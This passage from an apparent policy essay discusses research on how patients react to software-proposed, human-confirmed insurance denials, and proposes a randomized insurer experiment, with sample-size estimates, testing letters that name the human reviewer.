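No published study appears to have measured how real patients feel after software proposes a denial and a human confirms it. The Commonwealth Fund and KFF surveyed people about their own denials but did not compare reviewed denials with unreviewed ones.

Imagined refusals leave out much of what makes real ones unpleasant. A participant in Formosa's study who didn't get the ventilator in one story moved on to the next, whereas a real patient may be in pain or unable to work, and may spend hours on the phone. The decision-maker's identity also stands out more in a story of a few sentences than it would in a long letter about coverage criteria. Formosa and colleagues caution that people may not predict their own reactions well, especially in unfamiliar situations.

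Their stories also left out the wait for a decision. Human review takes time, and patients in Medicare's WISeR trial complained about delays and extra trips. Someone who prefers a doctor's refusal to an app's might feel differently if the doctor's answer took two weeks longer. A choice experiment could offer people an immediate answer from software or a later one from a doctor, and vary the delay to see how long they would wait. Formosa and colleagues recommend such experiments for studying how patients trade off different aspects of care.

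*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a study, conducted with one of Germany's largest savings banks, of how human involvement in AI-based financial advice affected customers' responses. An insurer could run a similar experiment without sending anyone an unreviewed refusal. Clinicians already review most refusals, so the insurer could randomly send patients either its standard letter or one that also names the reviewer and truthfully describes what that person read.

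The insurer would then ask both groups about satisfaction, fairness and trust, and count their appeals. If answers varied as much as in Formosa's study, about 210 patients in each group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.3 points in satisfaction. Detecting a difference of 0.08 points would take about 3,000 in each group. Angry patients might be more or less likely than others to answer, so the appeal records, which cover everyone, would be an important check.

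Independent doctors should also recheck a sample of the refusals from each group. If the more personal letter raised trust and reduced appeals, their findings would show whether it had mainly spared patients hopeless appeals or led them to accept wrong refusals.
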